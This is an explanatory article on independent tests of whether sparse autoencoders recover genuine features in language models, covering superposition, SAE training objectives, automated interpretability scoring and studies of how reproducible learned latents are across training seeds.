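# Independent tests of whether sparse autoencoders find real features in language models

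## What does a sparse autoencoder claim to find, and what would show the claim false?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, adopted SAEs because many of those directions seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script, legal terms or the number 5. It is easy to conclude from this that the SAE has found the concepts the language model itself uses. Since 2023, many people, most of them outside the companies that build the largest models, have tried to check whether that conclusion is correct.

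### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this research, the running sum that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 512 numbers per token. Most of these numbers, and most neurons, don't correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Readers can infer little from the fact that such a neuron fired, and researchers call it polysemantic.

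The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard studied in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Because of this overlap, an active feature adds a faint false signal to the readouts of other features, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, they are rarely active together and interference stays low.

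*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which two features share a single number. Feature A is stored as +1 and feature B as −1, so the stored number is A − B. The readout treats a positive value as A and a negative value as B. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both look absent. If each feature appears independently on 1% of tokens, this happens once in 10,000 tokens, and the readout captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout captures at most half of that variance, however rare the features are. The scheme therefore needs both sparse features and a nonlinear step to filter out the interference, and an SAE has a component for each.

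In the toy networks, the effect appeared as the theory predicts. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

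Elhage and colleagues were also unsure what a feature is. They considered calling any function of the input a feature, but this is too broad (a mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify). They also considered human-understandable properties, but this excludes anything a model knows and people don't. They leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. Without a settled definition, nobody can compare an SAE's output with a list of a language model's true features, so tests have to examine the consequences of the claim instead.

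### What the autoencoder computes

The superposition hypothesis, then, treats an activation x as a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where the f's are feature directions, more of them than x has dimensions, and nearly all the a's are zero on any given token. An SAE tries to recover that sum from the activations alone. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

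The encoder matrix E and bias b turn the activation into a long list z, with one entry per latent. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The columns of D are the decoder vectors, which together make up the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of a constant offset c and each active latent's decoder vector, scaled by that latent's entry in z. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty). Researchers usually fix each decoder vector at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

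In a small example, activations have two dimensions and three decoder vectors are spaced evenly round a circle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is √3/2, rounded. The encoder uses the same three directions, the biases are zero and λ is 0.1. If an activation contains only feature 1, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The loss is therefore just the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

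Now suppose the model adds feature 2 at strength 1. The activation becomes 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the SAE returns (1.5, 0). It misses feature 2 because the overlap with feature 1 cancels it exactly. The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90. The same mechanism applies to real activations, but they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so overlaps are usually much smaller.

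Even the easy case has a wrinkle. If the SAE gives latent 1 the value 1.95 instead of the correct 2, the error rises by a hair, the penalty falls by more, and the loss drops from 0.2 to 0.1975. The L1 penalty thus pays the SAE to understate everything. That is one reason why later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. The main ones in the tests are these:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original recipe, with the loss given above.
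- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK makes the same kind of cut across a whole batch of tokens, so a token with more going on can use more latents.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it stays silent, and penalises the number of active latents rather than their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and make each of them reconstruct the activation alone, so that the early, general latents can't leave their work to later specialists.

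Researchers report two numbers for nearly every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it measures sparsity. Explained variance measures reconstruction accuracy. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, so it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the mean. The loss has no term for whether d₁ is a direction the model uses. The claim that it is one therefore depends on an assumption, identified in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will align the decoder vectors with the model's own features.

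The format also builds in other assumptions, such as that a feature is a single straight direction. Shi and colleagues report a possible counterexample, in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane. No single latent can represent a circle, though several can each cover part of it. Whether this is a real counterexample remains unsettled, because compressing a set of correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle.

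### How an explanation gets a score

A dictionary has thousands or millions of latents, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use a language model. In the original procedure, the model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Given only that description, a model then predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token of other passages. The autointerp score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, report results for the first five latents of one dictionary, which helps correct for the bias of hand-picked examples. Among them, "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms and court case references scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11,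 meaning that the predictions tended slightly in the opposite direction from the actual activations.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so later work often uses a classification task instead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common forms. In detection, a language model gets the description and picks out the passages that contain a token on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, it gets the description and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

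The choice of passages affects the score considerably. If they mix a latent's strongest firings with random text, the score for a rarely active latent mostly tests whether a strong response can be told from none. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths because a polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to one thing when it fires strongly but to several when it fires weakly. Whatever the passages, the score measures how well a sentence of English predicts a latent's firing. A latent that fires on the word "the" can score very well whether or not the model uses that latent's direction.

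### The evidence that raised hopes

The first results on this measure were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that in early layers, latents scored far higher than individual neurons, residual-stream coordinates, random directions, and the components found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The lead shrank in deeper layers. At layer 4 the latents scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer their lead had almost disappeared. The team also edited activations to change which name a model used to complete a sentence like "Alice gave a snack to", and had to change fewer latents than principal components to shift the output by the same amount.

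In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model in more depth. They trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One team member blindly rated how well explanations fitted neurons and latents, with scores above 8 counting as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, and the median latent activation interval scored 12. One latent fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens where the latent was active. When they pinned latents at high values, the model produced text that matched the explanations. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 21% as much as deleting them did. Larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones, and a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights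 gave little they could interpret beyond single words. Even so, Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

Researchers then trained much larger SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic reported a dictionary of 34 million latents for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fired, according to Shi and colleagues. OpenAI trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, which gave people without a laboratory's budget a large collection to examine. The release notes included a warning, often overlooked in the excitement, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

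### Who does the testing

Nearly all of this early evidence came from the people who had built the SAEs. The later tests come mostly from others, including Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol, and Korznikov and colleagues at HSE University, the Applied AI Institute and other institutions. Further tests come from EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models; Decode Research, an interpretability group; fellows of MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced safety researchers; and researchers at companies that don't build frontier models.

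The tests are independent to varying degrees. Some of the key critical papers have co-authors at Google DeepMind, but that connection hardly weakens a paper that reports against a kind of tool the co-author's own laboratory had invested in. The line between laboratories and outsiders was never sharp, since Cunningham and colleagues, who helped start this research, were at EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Outsiders also depend on laboratories to release the models they test, which in practice means models like Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They can't retrain an SAE on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, so for the largest dictionaries they have to rely on the makers' own reports.

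### Three things "real features" can mean

Much of the argument about SAEs is confused because "real" covers at least three claims, and a result can refute one without refuting the others.

One claim is that the decomposition is unique. Each layer has one correct list of directions, and training finds as much of it as the dictionary has room for. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something close to this, an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. Shi and colleagues call the claim identification, and allow for differences in the order, sign and scale of the directions. Retraining can refute it. If two SAEs are trained on the same activations and differ only in their random starting weights, they should end up with the same latents, and a larger dictionary should keep what a smaller one found and add to it. Synthetic data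 permit a more direct check, because the experimenter chose the true directions. If runs disagree, a unique answer might still exist that training missed, but that wouldn't help anyone who wants to read the latents of a particular SAE. Agreement between runs doesn't prove the claim either, because they can share a bias.

A different claim is that the latents reflect what the model learned. Activations carry the structure of the text as well as the model's processing of it, and text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent most of the time. An SAE could pick up that structure even if the model had learned nothing. Random baselines test for this by training an SAE on a network with random weights, or by keeping the trained network and fixing parts of the SAE at random values, to see whether the scores fall. A latent that doesn't activate on text where the model demonstrably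 represents the labeled concept is also evidence against the claim, at least for that latent and label.

If a random network gets the same score as a trained one, the score can't be evidence of learned features, but the SAE may still have found some. Heap and colleagues make this point, and add that a random network performs a simple computation of its own, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Supporters also have a good reply, which Bricken and colleagues gave at the outset. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations gets no information about what the rest of the model does with them. So if deleting the Arabic latent makes Arabic text harder for the model to predict, the data alone can't explain that. The effect is good evidence that the direction matters to the output, but weaker evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units, because a blend of several related features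 would have sensible effects too.

The remaining claim is that SAEs are useful compared with simpler tools. To test it, researchers can compare SAEs on the same task with prompting, which means asking the model for what one wants, and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a concept from activations. Each method should get a fair amount of tuning. A loss for SAEs would be little evidence about whether a latent matches a feature, because the test measures usefulness. Similarly, an SAE that gives different latents on every run could still be useful for some job. A fair comparison is hard to design because a probe needs someone to name the concept and supply labels beforehand, while the attraction of an SAE is that it needs neither. A benchmark built from labelled concepts therefore tests SAEs under conditions that suit probes.

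## Do two training runs on the same data find the same features?

Researchers test whether the decomposition is unique by training a second SAE with a different seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights, and comparing the two. They can't match latents by number, because latent 17 in one run need not correspond to latent 17 in the other.

### Matching the latents

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary. If you shuffle the rows of the encoder matrix and rearrange the columns of the decoder matrix to match, the SAE still computes the same function. So before researchers can count how many latents two SAEs share, they have to pair them up, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

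Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The simplest method matches each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B. A1 is matched with B1 (similarity 0.95), A2 with B3 (0.72) and A3 also with B3 (0.90). If latents count as shared when their match has a similarity of at least 0.7, all three of A's latents are shared, even though A2 and A3 have the same partner and B2 has none. The count also depends on the direction of matching. From B to A, only two of the three latents are shared, because B2's nearest neighbour is A2, with a similarity of 0.60.

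One-to-one matching avoids this by giving every latent its own partner and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The best of the six possible pairings is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a total of 2.45. Pairing A2 with B3 instead would leave A3 with B2, and the total would drop to 2.22. A2 is therefore matched with B2, and because their similarity of 0.60 is below the threshold, A2 counts as unshared.

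Nobody could list all the pairings for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without listing them. It works with costs, here 1 minus the similarity:

1. It subtracts the smallest cost in each row from the whole row. The row for A2 starts as 0.85, 0.40, 0.28 and becomes 0.57, 0.12, 0.
2. It does the same for each column. The smallest remaining cost in B2's column is 0.12, so the row for A2 becomes 0.57, 0, 0.
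3. It looks for a full pairing that uses only zeros. The zeros are now at A1–B1, A2–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B3, so A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 qualifies.

The subtractions don't change which pairing is best. Every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so every pairing's total falls by the same amount. No entry is negative after the subtractions, so a pairing made only of zeros has the lowest possible total. In larger tables the zeros often don't allow a full pairing at first, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do. The running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI said in a blog post that matching SAEs with 131,000 latents takes eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

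### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026) used this algorithm in the best-known retraining test, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward block (MLP) of Pythia 160M. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. They then matched the latents twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

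By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Because 0.72 is close to the threshold, the 42% depends somewhat on where the threshold is set. The fraction was essentially unchanged when Paulo and Belrose used nearest neighbours instead, so cases like A2 in the table must be fairly rare in these dictionaries.

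Two runs might be too few, with each finding a different part of a longer list of features. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine in pairs. They found that 58% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in one other run, and about 35% had none in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never reappear, though nine runs are limited evidence of where the curve ends.

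In Llama 3 8B, the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. The first version of their paper, posted in January 2025, has the same main figures. The version published at the ICLR conference adds training details and a possible reason why TopK SAEs are unstable.

### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings:

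- **Dictionary size:** more latents meant less overlap.
- **Active latents:** a larger k also meant less overlap.
- **Training time:** longer training meant more overlap.
- **Layer:** overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.
- **Position:** in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, SAEs on feedforward outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream. In Pythia they didn't.
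- **Architecture:** on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, both the standard ReLU kind and a variant called Gated, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

The effect of dictionary size is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of one correct list of features. If every run drew its latents from the same finite list, a larger dictionary would cover more of it, and two large dictionaries should have more in common than two small ones. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common, and concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". But they trained every size on the same 8 billion tokens, which a larger dictionary has to spread over more latents. Since longer training raises overlap, some of the decline may have occurred because the large SAEs needed more training.

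They doubted that the disagreement between seeds came mainly from feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Absorption tends to increase with training, while the disagreement shrank.

### Latents that appear once can still make sense

The disagreement would matter less if the unshared latents were noise. To check, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write an explanation for every latent in two of the SAEs. They scored each explanation by detection, which measures how accurately it can be used to tell 100 passages where the latent fired from 100 where it didn't. The average accuracy was 0.72, while guessing would give 0.5.

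Latents that reappeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Another pair, with a similarity of 0.75, had nearly identical explanations, both about percent signs. Paulo and Belrose chose the mismatched pair because one explanation was good and the other poor, so it doesn't show that such latents are typical.

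Latents that appear in only one run are a problem for anyone who treats an SAE as a complete list of a model's features. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never learn that a latent for country names in court citations was possible. A good explanation of a latent doesn't show that it would reappear after retraining, so autointerp scores can't replace the comparison between seeds.

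Firing frequency doesn't reliably predict whether a latent will reappear in other runs either. The few latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Between those extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than latents that reappeared in every run.

### Why earlier comparisons looked better

Before this work, SAEs had seemed quite stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small. For each latent, they found the highest cosine similarity to any latent in a second run, and reported that the two runs had learned similar features. The random seed also determined the training text, so the two runs saw different text, which should have made their features less likely to match.

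Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve the language model's output when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. Two such runs learned quite different features, so evidently many sets of features can preserve a model's output about equally well. When they added a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers, two runs again learned similar features.

Paulo and Belrose summarise the earlier results as showing that more than 90% of latents are shared. Braun and colleagues gave no percentage, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reported that among ReLU SAEs of the same size on GPT-2, 94% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a decoder similarity above 0.7.

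Part of the gap between 94% and 42% could come from different matching criteria. The 94% figure is based on decoder vectors alone and lets two latents share a partner, while the 42% figure also requires the encoder vectors to agree. Changing the matching method made little difference in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, but the encoder requirement could still lower the count. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same criterion. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) addresses this by reporting the average best similarity, the share of latents with a nearest neighbour above 0.7, and the stricter two-matching count.

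Paulo and Belrose point to two other differences: the earlier SAEs were smaller, and they used ReLU instead of TopK. Size doesn't explain Braun and colleagues' result, because their dictionaries started with 46,080 latents and still had about 26,000 active at layer 6 after training, which is close to the 32,768 in the Pythia test. Architecture is the better explanation, because Paulo and Belrose saw the same difference when they trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off, where a tiny change in the weights can decide whether a latent fires, gives training more ways to reach a different result.

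However, TopK SAEs can be more consistent across seeds than ReLU SAEs. On DINOv2, a vision model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found a consistency score across seeds of 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for ReLU, at about 30 active latents. Results also differ between language models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between two seeds on a one-layer model trained on simple stories. A small model with simple training data is probably the easiest case for an SAE, so this result is little evidence that SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B would match as closely.

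### Runs that start from the same place

SAEs can agree partly because they were trained from the same random seed. Researchers had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depended on this. Gemma Scope therefore can't show how stable its latents are across seeds, and measuring that requires training new SAEs.

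*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) studied archetypal SAEs, a variant with a reputation for stability across runs, and measured how much a shared starting point can contribute to that stability. Giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting dictionary in every run, without any other part of the archetypal design, reduced the distance between matched dictionaries from 0.200 to 0.112 on Pythia 160M and from 0.433 to 0.068 on DINOv2. Both reduced distances were lower than those for the full archetypal design. Runs that start from the same dictionary tend to end with similar ones, so their agreement is not evidence that they have found the model's own features.

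### What chance agreement looks like

Researchers can't tell whether an average similarity of 0.3 shows weak agreement or none without knowing how well two dictionaries of random directions would match.

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0 and typically strays from it by about 1/√d. With 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, that is 0.036. But each latent is compared with F others and keeps only its best match, and the largest of F random draws is much bigger than a typical one. A standard approximation puts it at √(2 ln F) times the typical size, so:

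best match by chance ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384, ln F is 9.70, and √(19.4 / 768) is about 0.16. This approximation is slightly high, and the true average is nearer 0.14. The number of dimensions matters far more than the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary to 32,768 latents adds less than 0.01, while reducing the dimensions from 768 to 128 raises the estimate to 0.39.

The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is far more than chance would produce. A similarity of 0.7 in 768 dimensions is about 19 times the typical deviation, so random dictionaries would share almost no latents. Even the pairs on which the two matchings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33, about twice the chance level. These comparisons may overstate the agreement, because the formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Real activations vary much more along some directions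 than others, and two dictionaries concentrated in the same part of the space will match better than the formula predicts, even if the two runs found no individual latent in common.

### Reconstruction settles first

Two papers from ICML 2026 workshops used this kind of baseline to track agreement during training. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more exact chance level, within 0.03% of the average measured for random dictionaries. Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average best similarity of 0.73, which is 2.44 times chance.

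Liu found the same delay in three Pythia models. On Pythia 410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached similarities of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance when he trained them for long enough. This supports the suspicion that undertraining explains part of the effect of dictionary size. These multiples are higher than on the arithmetic model, but the agreement is probably lower. Pythia 410M has 1,024 dimensions, so chance similarity is around 0.13 for a dictionary of several thousand latents, and 4.5 times that is about 0.6.

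Liu also tested a common training technique that restarts latents that have stopped firing. Agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without restarts, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have given a misleadingly high estimate of reproducibility.

The other workshop paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports a similar delay for SAEs trained on a stored set of activations with limited compute. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors from different runs was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do in the model lagged behind. Because latents can point in similar directions before they behave alike, there is reason not to rely on decoder similarity alone.

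Data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE even at the smaller budgets. The share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test was much lower and kept rising, as these results for Gemma 2 2B show:

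| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared latents | ReLU, shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings for the BatchTopK SAE agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% passed the full test. Agreement on a partner does not show that two latents represent the same feature. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent fired on medical words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

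These runs may not be fully independent. Ghosh and colleagues say they varied only the data within each comparison, and in two of their three published examples the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had been different. If the runs did share a start, the table probably overstates how much two independent SAEs would have in common. Their theoretical result guarantees that the dictionaries converge with more data only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features, and the second condition is the point in dispute.

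A flat reconstruction curve is therefore a poor signal to stop training if the aim is to interpret individual latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. Stopping too early probably explains some published disagreement, but longer training didn't eliminate disagreement even on Liu's arithmetic model, where agreement levelled off at 0.73 after more than 1,000 epochs. When a latent doesn't reappear, the second SAE may lack it or may cover the same part of the space with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examines the latter possibility.

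## Why do training runs disagree, and do the unstable latents matter?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can disagree because each got stuck at a different imperfect solution, in which case a better training method should make them agree more. They can also disagree because several descriptions of the activations are equally good under the loss, and then no amount of training will make them agree.

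### Imperfect solutions and equally good ones

Finding the best sparse dictionary for a set of activations is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. SAE training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps until small steps no longer help. Different starts can lead to different end points, called local optima. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tested how well SAEs recover known directions. They built artificial data from 100 directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, so that the data almost certainly had a single correct dictionary. Ordinary TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of only 0.479. A variant that puts its latents in a fixed order reached 0.814, with less than a third of the reconstruction error, so a better dictionary existed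 than the one ordinary training found.

Song and colleagues adapted a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most k dictionary directions, the SAE must reconstruct it without error, and no activation may have two such descriptions. The theorem also requires 940,800 suitably chosen examples for 16 latents with three active, and for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. These requirements are probably much stricter than necessary, because TopK SAEs in their own 16-feature test reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary with 50,000 examples.

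The requirement that no activation has two descriptions is harder to dismiss. It fails when several features share a plane. Suppose activations are spread evenly in every direction of a plane, and one SAE covers it with the three directions from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Another SAE has the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees, with e₁ = (0.5, 0.87), e₂ = (−1, 0) and e₃ = (0.5, −0.87). The activation (1.5, 0.87) is both 2d₁ + d₂ and 2e₁ + e₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents whose strengths add up to 3, so neither reconstruction nor sparsity favors one over the other. Yet the closest directions in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a comparison at the usual threshold of 0.7 would match none of their latents.

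The tie depends on how the data are spread. If most activations lay exactly along d₁, d₂ or d₃, the SAE with those directions could describe (2, 0) with one latent at strength 2. The other SAE would need two latents, 2e₁ + 2e₃, so the sparsity term would favour the d's. Researchers call this problem basis ambiguity. It arises only where the data have no such preferred directions or where training can't detect them.

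A dictionary with too many or too few latents can also make runs disagree. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the features well (0.95), but two runs agreed less (0.77) because each had spare latents and used them differently. Low agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the latents are wrong. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery dropped to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

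### How often a latent comes back

To study individual latents, Gerasimov and colleagues at the company T-Tech trained 96 SAEs for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. All were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on a billion tokens from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. The order of the data was the same in every run, and only the starting weights differed. They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, using nearest neighbours among the decoder vectors and the usual threshold of 0.7. The estimate of a latent's reappearance probability is then

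p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is 95 and Xᵢ is the number of SAEs that contain a match for latent i. A latent with matches in 57 of the 95 gets 0.6. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which here means 91 or more matches, or four or fewer.

The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest fell in between. Elsewhere the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are approximate.

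The 10% counts only latents that are missing from nearly every other run, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 30% overlaps that Paulo and Belrose reported. The figure to compare with 42% is the mean of 0.75, because the average chance of finding a match in another run is also the expected share of latents that two runs have in common. The 10% is closer in meaning to the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in none of eight other runs.

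Several things could explain the remaining gap, including Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement for encoder vectors. One-to-one matching explains little of it, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried that method and got nearly the same set of matched latents. The unstable share depends heavily on the model and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and between 0.5% and 4.2% at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the dictionary to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

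The number of active latents (k) can matter even more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M at each of three values of k, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 SAEs never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

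As with Liu's SAEs, longer training helped only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. Local optima could explain the remainder, since more training doesn't necessarily get an SAE out of a local optimum.

### Removing the unstable latents

The disagreement would be harmless if the unstable latents did nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by setting groups of latents to zero after the encoder had run. They compared N randomly chosen stable latents with 4N unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable group therefore had about 1.6 times as many firings in total.

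Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable latents reduced it substantially. The stable latents also mattered far more when the team put the reduced reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. The unstable group fired more in total, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. But the test averages over all tokens and over random groups, so it could miss a single unstable latent that matters a lot in a few unusual passages.

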